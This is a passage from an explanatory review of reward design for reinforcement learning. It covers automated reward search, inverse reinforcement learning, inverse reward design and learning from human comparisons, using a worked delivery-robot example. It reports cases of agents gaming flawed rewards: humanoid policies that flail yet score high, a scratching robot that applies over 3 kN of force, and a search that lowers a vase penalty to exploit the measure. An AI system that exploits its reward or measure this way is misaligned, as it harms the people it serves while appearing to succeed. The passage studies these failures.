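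REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of only the best one, performed best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently outperformed the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine of the tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing each agent as it was when its own reward peaked during training
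- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

The other 26 included plausible ideas such as giving the model tips on reward design or the simulator's source code. Many of the researchers' own proposals also made no clear difference. The researchers then made small changes to RDA, trying 24 versions in all, and arrived at two simple methods that ranked first and second overall.

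Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is probably because most candidates are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLREF* that a model that rewrites the whole reward each time can also lose terms that were working. Their system stores useful terms and builds each new reward as a weighted sum of them.

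Feedback between rounds may also matter less than it seems. In the original Eureka experiments, two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single batch of 32. But when the BIRD researchers gave Eureka 16 candidates in total on ten robot-arm tasks, the number of rounds made little difference on seven. On the other three, a single round did worst.

The search also didn't converge on the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with each benchmark. The researchers measured the distance between the two on a scale where 0 means both rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, most methods started about 0.2 from the reference and moved slightly further away. Rewards closer to the reference didn't reliably train better agents. This fits the earlier experiments with food and worms, where the best reward suited the learner.

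### High scores and human judgement

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also checks the scores against human judgement. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well on the robot-arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks (walking and crawling).

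Of 67 learned humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. To check whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the fault was in the reference reward, which for walking combines upright posture, speed and low effort.

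In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's arm. One policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kN of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for the patient's preferences.

The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. They also agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Still, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, and the results for the hopping controller and the scratching robot don't depend on subjective judgment.

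Watching videos wouldn't have solved the scratching problem, because force is hard to see. The vision-language model was also inaccurate on policies with high benchmark scores, where its completion ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. If that holds in larger samples, a search that relies on such a model will get less dependable guidance as its agents improve.

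### What search can fix and what it inherits

Search is good at fixing mistakes that lower the measured score. If the delivery robot stands still because the delivery reward is too small, it delivers nothing, and the program tries other weights. The program can also find useful weights that a designer probably wouldn't guess, such as a small penalty for thirst.

A mistake in the measure is more serious, because the search will favour weights that exploit it. Suppose the designer has set the vase penalty at 5, so the robot takes the eight-step route and leaves the vase intact. She then uses a program to find the weights that give the most deliveries per hour. With a penalty below 4, the robot delivers sooner by taking the four-step route, but it breaks the vase. The program will therefore lower the penalty below 4. Counting broken vases in the measure would prevent this, but only if the designer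 thought to include them.

Because the reward is still a written formula, she can see that the penalty has dropped, but she may not be able to tell whether the change is harmful. The bird that caught the most worms also had strange-looking weights, and those helped it do what its designers wanted. To find out, she has to watch what the robot does, preferably in a house with vases.

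## The case for learning the reward from demonstrations

A program that searches for a reward still needs someone to write down what success means, whereas IRL starts from examples. Most people can carry a package across a house without breaking a vase, even if they couldn't say how many extra steps avoiding it is worth. IRL is meant to estimate that number from what they do.

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng presented three algorithms for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

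### Showing a trade-off instead of stating it

Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that they could both drive competently but weren't confident they could write down exact weights for everything a driver balances, from following distance to a slight preference for the middle lane. They add that a reward that is easy to state in English, such as the "personal happiness" a driver may be maximising, can be useless to a programmer until someone turns it into a formula about cars and lanes.

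People teach each other to drive by demonstrating, and Abbeel and Ng think machines should learn the same way. Demonstrations can also be cheap to collect. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that carmakers can learn from the way their customers already drive.

Ng and Russell also had a scientific motive. Biologists who model a foraging bee as a reward maximiser don't know how it weighs nectar against distance, time and predators, so they have to infer the weights from its flights.

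### Copying actions or inferring a reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy the demonstrator by predicting their action from the state. The method needs no reward, simulator or trial and error. It works well as long as the robot stays in situations like those in the demonstrations.

Small errors can add up for a clone, a policy trained to copy the demonstrator's actions. If it picks a wrong action in 1% of steps, it completes an 8-step trip without an error about 92% of the time, but a 100-step trip only 37% of the time. After an error, it may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to go wrong again.

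Copying an expert can also fail when the surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng note that a car can't simply retrace an expert's path along a highway, because the traffic is different each time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states more generally that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while a learned reward still applies. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

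Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that a model that only summarised past behaviour couldn't predict what a lower tax would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car owners wanted from the way they bought and traded cars, then computed what the same people would do under other tax rates.

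The inferred reward has to be right about the things that matter in the new setting. That is hard to guarantee, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. IRL algorithms differ largely in how they choose among those rewards.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell begin with an easy case, in which the program is given a description of how the environment works and the action the expert takes in every state. They assume that the expert's policy is optimal, and the program searches for a reward R(s) for each state s.

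Let V(s) be the expert's expected return from state s onwards. Because the reward depends only on the current state, the agent collects R(s) whatever it does next, so only the next state matters. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the expert's action a₁ is optimal if it leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action a does:

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

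Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The values V themselves depend on the rewards. In matrix form V = R + γP₁V, where P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

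R is the only unknown in the condition and is multiplied only by known numbers, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities, which standard software solves easily.

The delivery robot's house is a small example. D is again the delivery reward, c the penalty per step and w the vase penalty. If the owner carries the package by the long route, and that is the best choice, we can infer only that w ≥ 4c and D ≥ 8c. Both w = 5c and w = 5,000c fit the walk. Setting all three weights to zero also fits, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward.

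Ng and Russell therefore choose, from the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, the one that maximises the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best action, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. They also cap the size of each reward, since otherwise the margin could grow without limit. The result is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities.

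Suppose c is 1 and the cap is 20. The long route's lead over the next-best option is the smaller of w − 4 and D − 8. With a small λ, the programme raises D to the cap for a lead of 12, and sets w to 16, the lowest value that preserves this lead. With λ above 0.5, the penalty outweighs the benefit of a wider lead, so the programme sets D to 8 and w to 4, and all three options tie. Raising λ therefore lowers the estimated value of a vase from 16 steps to 4, even though the owner's behaviour is the same.

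The third algorithm is for the more realistic case where the program has only some recorded trips. As The Gradient explains, the algorithm compares the expert with a growing collection of other policies. It picks weights that give the expert a higher score than all of them, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but used it to find a policy that would do about as well as the expert under the expert's true reward weights, without needing to recover those weights.

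Write θ for the list of weights and μ(π) for a policy's feature expectation. The policy's expected return is then θ·μ(π), the sum of each weight times its total. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectation, which the program estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. If a policy's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra. The second assumes that θ has a length of at most 1, which is hardly restrictive because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which policy is best. The bound holds for every such θ, so it holds for the expert's weights even if nobody ever finds out what they are.

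The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, compute its totals, and return to step 2.

For the delivery robot, list the totals in the order deliveries, steps, broken vases. The owner's long route has totals (1, 8, 0) and the short route has (1, 4, 1). Let the robot also have the option of wandering about for 20 steps without delivering anything, with totals (0, 20, 0). If the search starts from a robot that stays still, it goes like this:

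| Round | Policies found so far | Weight per delivery | Weight per step | Weight per vase | Best option under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying still | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0 | Wandering |
| 2 | Staying still, wandering | 1 | 0 | 0 | Short and long route tie |
| 3 | Staying still, wandering, short route | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | Long route |

In the first round, the owner differs from a motionless robot most obviously by walking a lot, so the weights reward walking. The robot then wanders, and the second set of weights corrects for that. Suppose the robot takes the short route after the tie in round 2. The third set of weights penalises broken vases, so the robot takes the long route and its totals match the owner's exactly.

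These final weights put no penalty on steps and make one vase count as much as one delivery, which may not be what the owner believes. Abbeel and Ng state that their method doesn't necessarily recover the true reward. The guarantee covers only the behaviour, and only in the environment where the totals match.

Matching also reproduces mistakes. If the owner takes the short route once in ten trips by accident, the average demonstrated totals become (1, 7.6, 0.1). No single route has those totals. The robot can match them by choosing a route at random before each trip, taking the long route 90% of the time and the short route, which breaks a vase, 10% of the time. Abbeel and Ng allow such mixtures, or let the designer look through the policies and choose one.

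They also proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In one test, the agent moved around a grid of 16,384 squares, in which a few large blocks carried rewards. A program that copied the expert needed an example for each square it might land on. IRL had only 64 weights to learn, most of them zero, and came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations.

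### Five ways of driving

Abbeel and Ng's better-known experiment used a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad.

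| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

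The weights make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. They are negative for the two careful drivers, positive for the two who aimed at other cars, and close to zero for the one who ignored them.

Two minutes was also much less data than the theory requires. With 15 features, it would take about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a return within 10% of the largest possible one. The proof covers the worst case, and this highway was evidently much easier.

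The match was looser on some other features. The driver who tried to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, against 32% for the learned policy. In each case the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, then a person inspected the results and picked a policy. The demonstrator never wrote down a true reward, so nobody could score the policies against one. The experiment shows that IRL can learn a driving style from very little data, but it doesn't show how well the learned weights would work on a different road.

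### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same totals, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing between them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrated totals. Maximising entropy, a measure of randomness, avoids adding preferences that the demonstrations don't support.

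When actions have certain outcomes, this principle leads to the rule for soft policies, in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(path) = e^(θ·f) / Z

Here f is the path's list of feature totals, and Z is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A demonstrator who follows this formula sometimes takes a worse path, so a single mistake doesn't rule out the true weights.

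The program then looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is θ·f − log Z. The slope of the first term with respect to θ is f, and the slope of log Z is the average of f over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. So the direction of improvement, or gradient, is

gradient = demonstrated features − expected features

If the demonstrator breaks fewer vases than the current weights predict, the program makes the vase penalty larger. When the predicted totals match the demonstrator's, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

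Suppose the program's current guess for the delivery robot's reward weights is 10 for a delivery, −1 for a step and −5 for a vase. As before, these weights give the short route a probability of 0.24, the long route 0.67 and staying still 0.09. The owner demonstrates the long route. The program multiplies the gradient by a small number, here 0.1, and adds the result to the weights.

| Feature | Demonstrated | Expected | Gradient | Old weight | New weight |
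|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1 | 0.91 | +0.09 | 10 | 10.01 |
| Steps | 8 | 6.30 | +1.70 | −1 | −0.83 |
| Broken vases | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −5 | −5.02 |

With the new weights, the long route has a probability of 0.82, the short route 0.15 and staying still 0.03. The demonstration has become more likely, but mainly because each step is now penalised less. The vase penalty has hardly changed, since the routes differ by four steps and only one vase.

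If the owner never takes any other route and the program considers only these three options, the step weight keeps rising and eventually becomes positive. Including wandering as an option prevents this for the same reason as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm: once steps earn a reward, the model predicts a lot of wandering that the owner never does.

An occasional mistake by the owner helps determine w, for which the inequalities gave only a lower limit. If the owner takes the long route nine times and the short route once, the learned weights must make the long route nine times as likely. Its reward must therefore be higher by log 9, or about 2.2, so w = 4c + 2.2. If the robot then uses these weights to find the best route, instead of choosing routes at random with the owner's frequencies, it takes the long route every time and avoids the vases that the owner sometimes breaks.

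### From three routes to a city

A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the expected feature totals in two passes. The first works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials of the rewards for all the ways to finish from each place, which gives the probability of each turn. The second works forwards from the origin, using those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each road. Multiplying each road's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives the totals.

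They applied this to trips by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The 22 features included the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The trips had different destinations, but the researchers assumed that the drivers' weights were the same on every trip, so they could learn a single reward from thousands of trips. The resulting model predicted the drivers' routes better than one that assumed they took the fastest route.

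A flaw of the path formula is that it models the demonstrator as reckless when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another is a gamble that earns 4 or −4 with equal probability, which averages 0. The formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, and e⁴ is so large that the gamble gets a probability of 91%.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains a later version, maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, not in what happens next. This version averages the reward before taking the exponential, which lowers the probability of choosing the gamble to 27%. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy is almost identical to models that economists had developed separately to study people's choices over time.

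### Keeping a range of possible rewards

Each method so far ends with one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 to keep a probability for every candidate reward instead. Their method, Bayesian IRL, starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any demonstration. It then updates the prior with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

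The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. The parameter α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action.

Suppose the delivery is worth 10, a step costs 1, and the vase penalty is equally likely to be 0, 3, 5 or 50. Treat the choice of route as a single action and set α to 1. The owner then takes the long route:

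| Vase penalty | Before | After one trip | After ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 36% | 6% |
| 50 | 25% | 48% | 94% |

One trip almost rules out a penalty of 0 but does little to distinguish 5 from 50. A robot that tracks all four possible penalties can allow for this uncertainty, for example by asking the owner before it goes near an expensive-looking vase. Ten trips favour 50, because an owner with a penalty of 5 would probably have taken the short route by mistake at least once.

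Keeping so many possible reward functions takes a lot of computation. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as of 2022 researchers had made Bayesian IRL work only in fairly simple environments, such as small grids.

Ziebart and colleagues also criticise how the Bayesian model represents the demonstrator's choices. They describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. At the first junction, the Bayesian model compares only the best route after each turn, so it gives each turn a probability of 50%. The route that stands alone therefore gets 50%, while the other two get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the junctions come in a different order and the probabilities change. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

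### Learning by trying to fool a classifier

Abbeel and Ng's loop can also be seen as a contest between two programs. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes one program that searches for a way to distinguish the expert from every imitator so far, and another that searches for a policy the first will misclassify as the expert. In this description, what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function is the first program's classifier.

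Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the discriminator, receives pairs of states and actions and estimates whether each pair came from the demonstrator or the agent. The other controls the agent, which receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Training continues until the discriminator is no more accurate than chance. GAIL needs neither a fixed list of features nor an exact model of the environment.

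But when the imitation is perfect, the discriminator outputs 50% for every action. A uniform reward like this can't train another agent, so GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward. It therefore lacks the main advantage that Ng and Russell claimed for IRL.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, is an attempt to get the reward back. It restricts the discriminator's estimate to the form

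D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is a function that the network learns. If the demonstrator takes the action with probability p, then the best possible estimate is p / (p + π), so f has to equal log p. That is still informative when the agent has caught up and D is 50%. For a demonstrator who follows the probabilities 0.67 and 0.24 for the long and short routes, f is −0.41 and −1.41. The difference of 1 is exactly the difference between the two routes' returns.

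AIRL then splits f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the same form as the potential-based bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell used for reward shaping. They can absorb whatever depends on the layout of the training environment. The designer discards h and trains new agents on g. Under some restrictive conditions, such as deterministic outcomes for actions and a true reward that depends only on the state, g equals the true reward apart from a constant.

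*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats AIRL as an approximation to maximum-entropy IRL and notes that AIRL has worked on simulated robots with continuous movements, which methods that have to list every state cannot handle.

### What the designer still chooses

IRL learns the weights from demonstrations, but in most of these methods the designer still picks the features. Suppose the delivery robot records deliveries and steps but not broken vases. The owner's long route makes 1 delivery in 8 steps. A route that knocks over a vase can have the same totals, so a robot could match the owner's totals perfectly and break a vase on every trip. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loss from an incomplete list of features is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward that the features miss. This guarantee is much less reassuring if the features leave out pedestrians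 than if they leave out a slight preference for one lane.

The number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of features. With one feature for every combination of state and action, the reward can represent any preference, but the demonstrations don't determine its value in states that the demonstrator never visited. In Abbeel and Ng's grid test, specifying in advance which blocks carried rewards reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A neural network can build its own features from raw images, but then the designer can no longer read the reward and check it.

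Someone also has to choose the demonstrators. The algorithm worked as intended when it learned a reward for collisions from the driver who aimed at other cars. A less obvious choice is which demonstrations to keep. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of their taxi trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles, so they had to judge which trips showed a driver trying to get somewhere.

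The demonstrator model may be the hardest choice to check. In the Bayesian example, which assumed α = 1, one trip by the long route left a 1% probability that the owner doesn't care about vases at all. If the designer thinks the owner is careless and sets α to 0.1, the same trip leaves a probability of 19%. If the designer assumes the owner never makes mistakes, the probability is zero, and penalties of 5 and 50 stay equally likely however many times the owner takes the long route.

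## The case for treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

A designer who tests a reward until the robot behaves well has shown that the reward works in the places where she tested it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should conclude only this. Their method, inverse reward design, resembles IRL, but its evidence is a reward someone wrote instead of a task someone performed.

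*Inverse Reward Design* compares interpreting a written reward to interpreting speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually infer that the others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, a reader can infer more about what a designer wants from a written reward by knowing what else she could have written and where she expected the robot to work.

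In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagines a company that makes robots for tidying living rooms. The company builds mock homes in a warehouse, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot does well in all of them. The finished reward is good evidence of what the engineers want in situations that came up in the warehouse, but weak evidence of what they want in other situations the robot might meet in a customer's home.

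### From one written reward to many possible true ones

The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training setting. Let V be the return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that a written reward produces there. Then

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

where β measures how well the designer chooses. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at a high β she almost always picks one that works about as well as any. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

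P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × e^(βV) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(βV) over every reward the designer could have written. If we didn't divide by Z, a candidate reward that gave every behaviour a high return would look likely whatever she wrote.

The delivery robot again earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 per step, and the vase penalty is equally likely to be 0, 3, 5 or 50. In this example, β is 1 and the robot always takes the best route. One designer tunes the reward in a house without vases and never mentions them. Another works in the original house, where a vase stands on the short route, and chooses 5 from the same four penalties.

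| True vase penalty | Before | Designer tested without vases | Designer tested with a vase and wrote 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The house without vases gives no information about the vase penalty, so the first designer's probabilities don't change. The second designer's reward sends the robot the long way round, which would be a poor choice if vases were worthless. The number she wrote affects the probabilities only through the robot's behaviour, so the last column would be the same if she had written 50, which also sends the robot the long way.

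The calculation is hard because Z has one term for each reward the designer could have written, and each term requires working out how the robot would behave under that reward, which may take a full training run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two shortcuts. The first uses a random sample of rewards instead of all of them. The second runs the robot in the training setting with the written reward, treats the result as β demonstrations, and applies maximum-entropy IRL. For the second designer, this shortcut gives 1%, 14%, 36% and 48%, very close to the exact answer.

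### Planning for the worst case

If the robot chooses the route with the highest average return over all the candidates, it behaves as if the average weights were the true ones, and its uncertainty has no further effect. With the first designer's four candidates, the average vase penalty is 14.5, so the robot takes the long route, but only because one of the candidates is 50. Without that candidate, the remaining penalties are 0, 3 and 5, and their average is about 2.7. The short route is then worth about 3.3 on average and the long route 2, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

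Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the plan with the best worst case, which in both examples is the long route.

This caution departs from the standard advice to maximise expected return. Hadfield-Menell concedes to AXRP that an unfamiliar patch of ground could be a magic carpet that takes the robot straight to its goal. He defends caution as a simple way to allow for catastrophes without specifying how likely they are.

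Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every plan's return under one candidate reward doesn't change which plan is best under that candidate, but it can change which candidate looks worst. Hadfield-Menell says his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely for this reason. The remedy is to give one outcome, the reference point, the same value under every candidate. The choice of outcome determines what the robot does when it is unsure.

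Suppose the tests in the house without vases also leave open whether a delivery is worth 6 or 20. The robot now has to deliver in the original house, and the possible vase penalties are 0, 3 and 5. The table shows the worst case for each option.

| Outcome set to 0 | Short route | Long route | Staying still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying still | −3 | −2 | 0 | Stays still |
| The usual trip from the tests | −5 | −4 | −16 | Long route |

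If the reference is staying still, the robot moves only if it is sure a delivery is worth the trouble. It tries to do something close to what it did in the tests if the reference is the usual trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several references and found that the second kind worked best, probably because their test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

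### Unexpected lava

Their main experiment used grid maps on which a robot had to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not foreseen. The researchers counted how often the robot's path touched lava when it used inverse reward design and when it simply maximised the written reward.

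In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the tests gave no information about lava's weight in the reward. A second version modelled specification gaming. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but over lava one registered the target and the other registered grass. A robot whose reward used only the first sensor would head for the lava. The cautious robot also considered rewards based on the other sensor, since these would have worked equally well in training. It therefore went to the target that both sensors recognised.

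The other two versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. Many other formulas would have led to the same behaviour in training but given lava very different values, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava. In the last version, a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used those labels.

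Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that inverse reward design reliably kept the robot off the lava in the first two versions and did about as well with the linear formula. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. No human designer took part, and in the first two versions the researchers picked the written reward at random. The experiment therefore tests the inference and the planning, but not whether people choose rewards the way the model assumes.

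### A separate reward for each house

If a written reward is only evidence about one setting, a designer doesn't have to find a single reward that works everywhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a different reward for each training environment, and the method combines them by multiplying the likelihoods from the formula above.

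Suppose a delivery is worth 100, each step subtracts 1, and the owner values a vase at 50 steps. In one house, avoiding the vase adds 40 steps, so the robot should avoid it, and any penalty above 40 works. The designer sets it to 1,000. In another house, avoiding the vase adds 60 steps, so the robot should take the short route, and she leaves the penalty at 0. Both penalties are far from 50, but the software can infer from the two together that the true penalty is probably between 40 and 60. With a single reward for both houses, she would have had to find that range herself.

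Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The participants, recruited online, saw the path the robot should take and adjusted the weights with sliders until the robot followed it. Each person tried both methods, writing one reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each.

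On average, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than designing a single reward, and participants rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. Separate rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the amount by which the robot's return falls short of the best possible return. Part of this improvement could have come from the inference, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards. That helped, but separate rewards still did better.

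In follow-up studies on a wider range of grid maps, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. They helped less with all five, because the designer still had to balance every terrain at once, and less with two, because the problem was easy either way. The time saved was no longer statistically significant with three, seven or nine maps. In all these studies, the participants already knew the right path, which designers usually have to work out for themselves.

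### Learning from comparisons

A reward that works in testing mostly shows which behaviour the designer likes best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. When the program picks a $6 flight with a stop over a $7 nonstop one, she adds a penalty for stops. The program then picks the $7 flight, and she never notices that she forgot about overnight flights.

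Their system asks Alice to choose between two rewards, one that would lead an agent to buy the $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the second reward shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth at least $2 to her. In simulations, as few as five small questions like this led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. A program answered the questions, though, and real designers may find it harder to compare two bad options.

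People can also compare behaviour directly, without seeing any rewards. The usual model of their choices is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the total reward of each recording. If the vase penalty is 5, the long route is worth 2 and the short one 1, so the owner should prefer the long route 73% of the time. If the penalty is 0, she should prefer it only 2% of the time.

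In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers repeatedly collect people's comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fit a reward model to them, and train the agent on that model. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to complex tasks in 2017, and developers have since used it to train chatbots.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

The formulas for comparisons and written rewards look alike because both describe a person who chooses among options and is more likely to choose better ones. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes how Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended this idea to many kinds of feedback in 2020 and called it reward-rational choice.

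| Evidence | What the person chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The better of two recordings | The two recordings |
| Demonstration | A way to do the task | Every possible way |
| Correction | A push on the robot's arm | Every possible push |
| Off switch | Whether to stop the robot | Stopping it or letting it continue |
| Written reward | A reward function | Every reward they could have written |

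Software can combine a written reward with other evidence of what the designer wants by multiplying their likelihoods. Suppose the designer who tested without vases now watches recordings of both routes in the original house and prefers the long one. Her four probabilities change from 25% each to 1%, 13%, 36% and 50%, the same as those of the designer who tested with a vase.

Some evidence of what people want is available without asking them. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that an intact vase in a busy room is evidence that the owner cares about it, because otherwise she would probably have broken it by now. Their program considers what she might have done before the robot arrived and infers a reward that explains the current state of the room. It then adds this reward to the written one, with a weight that the designer chooses.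 But the program learns little from a vase in a corner where she rarely walks, because it would probably have survived anyway. The two rewards can also conflict, for example when the owner of a messy room asks the robot to clean it.

Demonstrations are hard to fit into the general scheme, because nobody can list every way to do a task. Brown and colleagues instead treat a good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far, and a bad one as worse. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, learns from these rankings and from comparisons at the same time. It beat the common approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each.

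Brown and colleagues compared different mixes of feedback, keeping the total amount roughly constant, and found that no mix was best on every task. Good demonstrations alone did best on two tasks, good demonstrations with comparisons on a third, and a mix of everything on the fourth. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so the results don't show which kinds people find easiest to give accurately.

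### Too much caution

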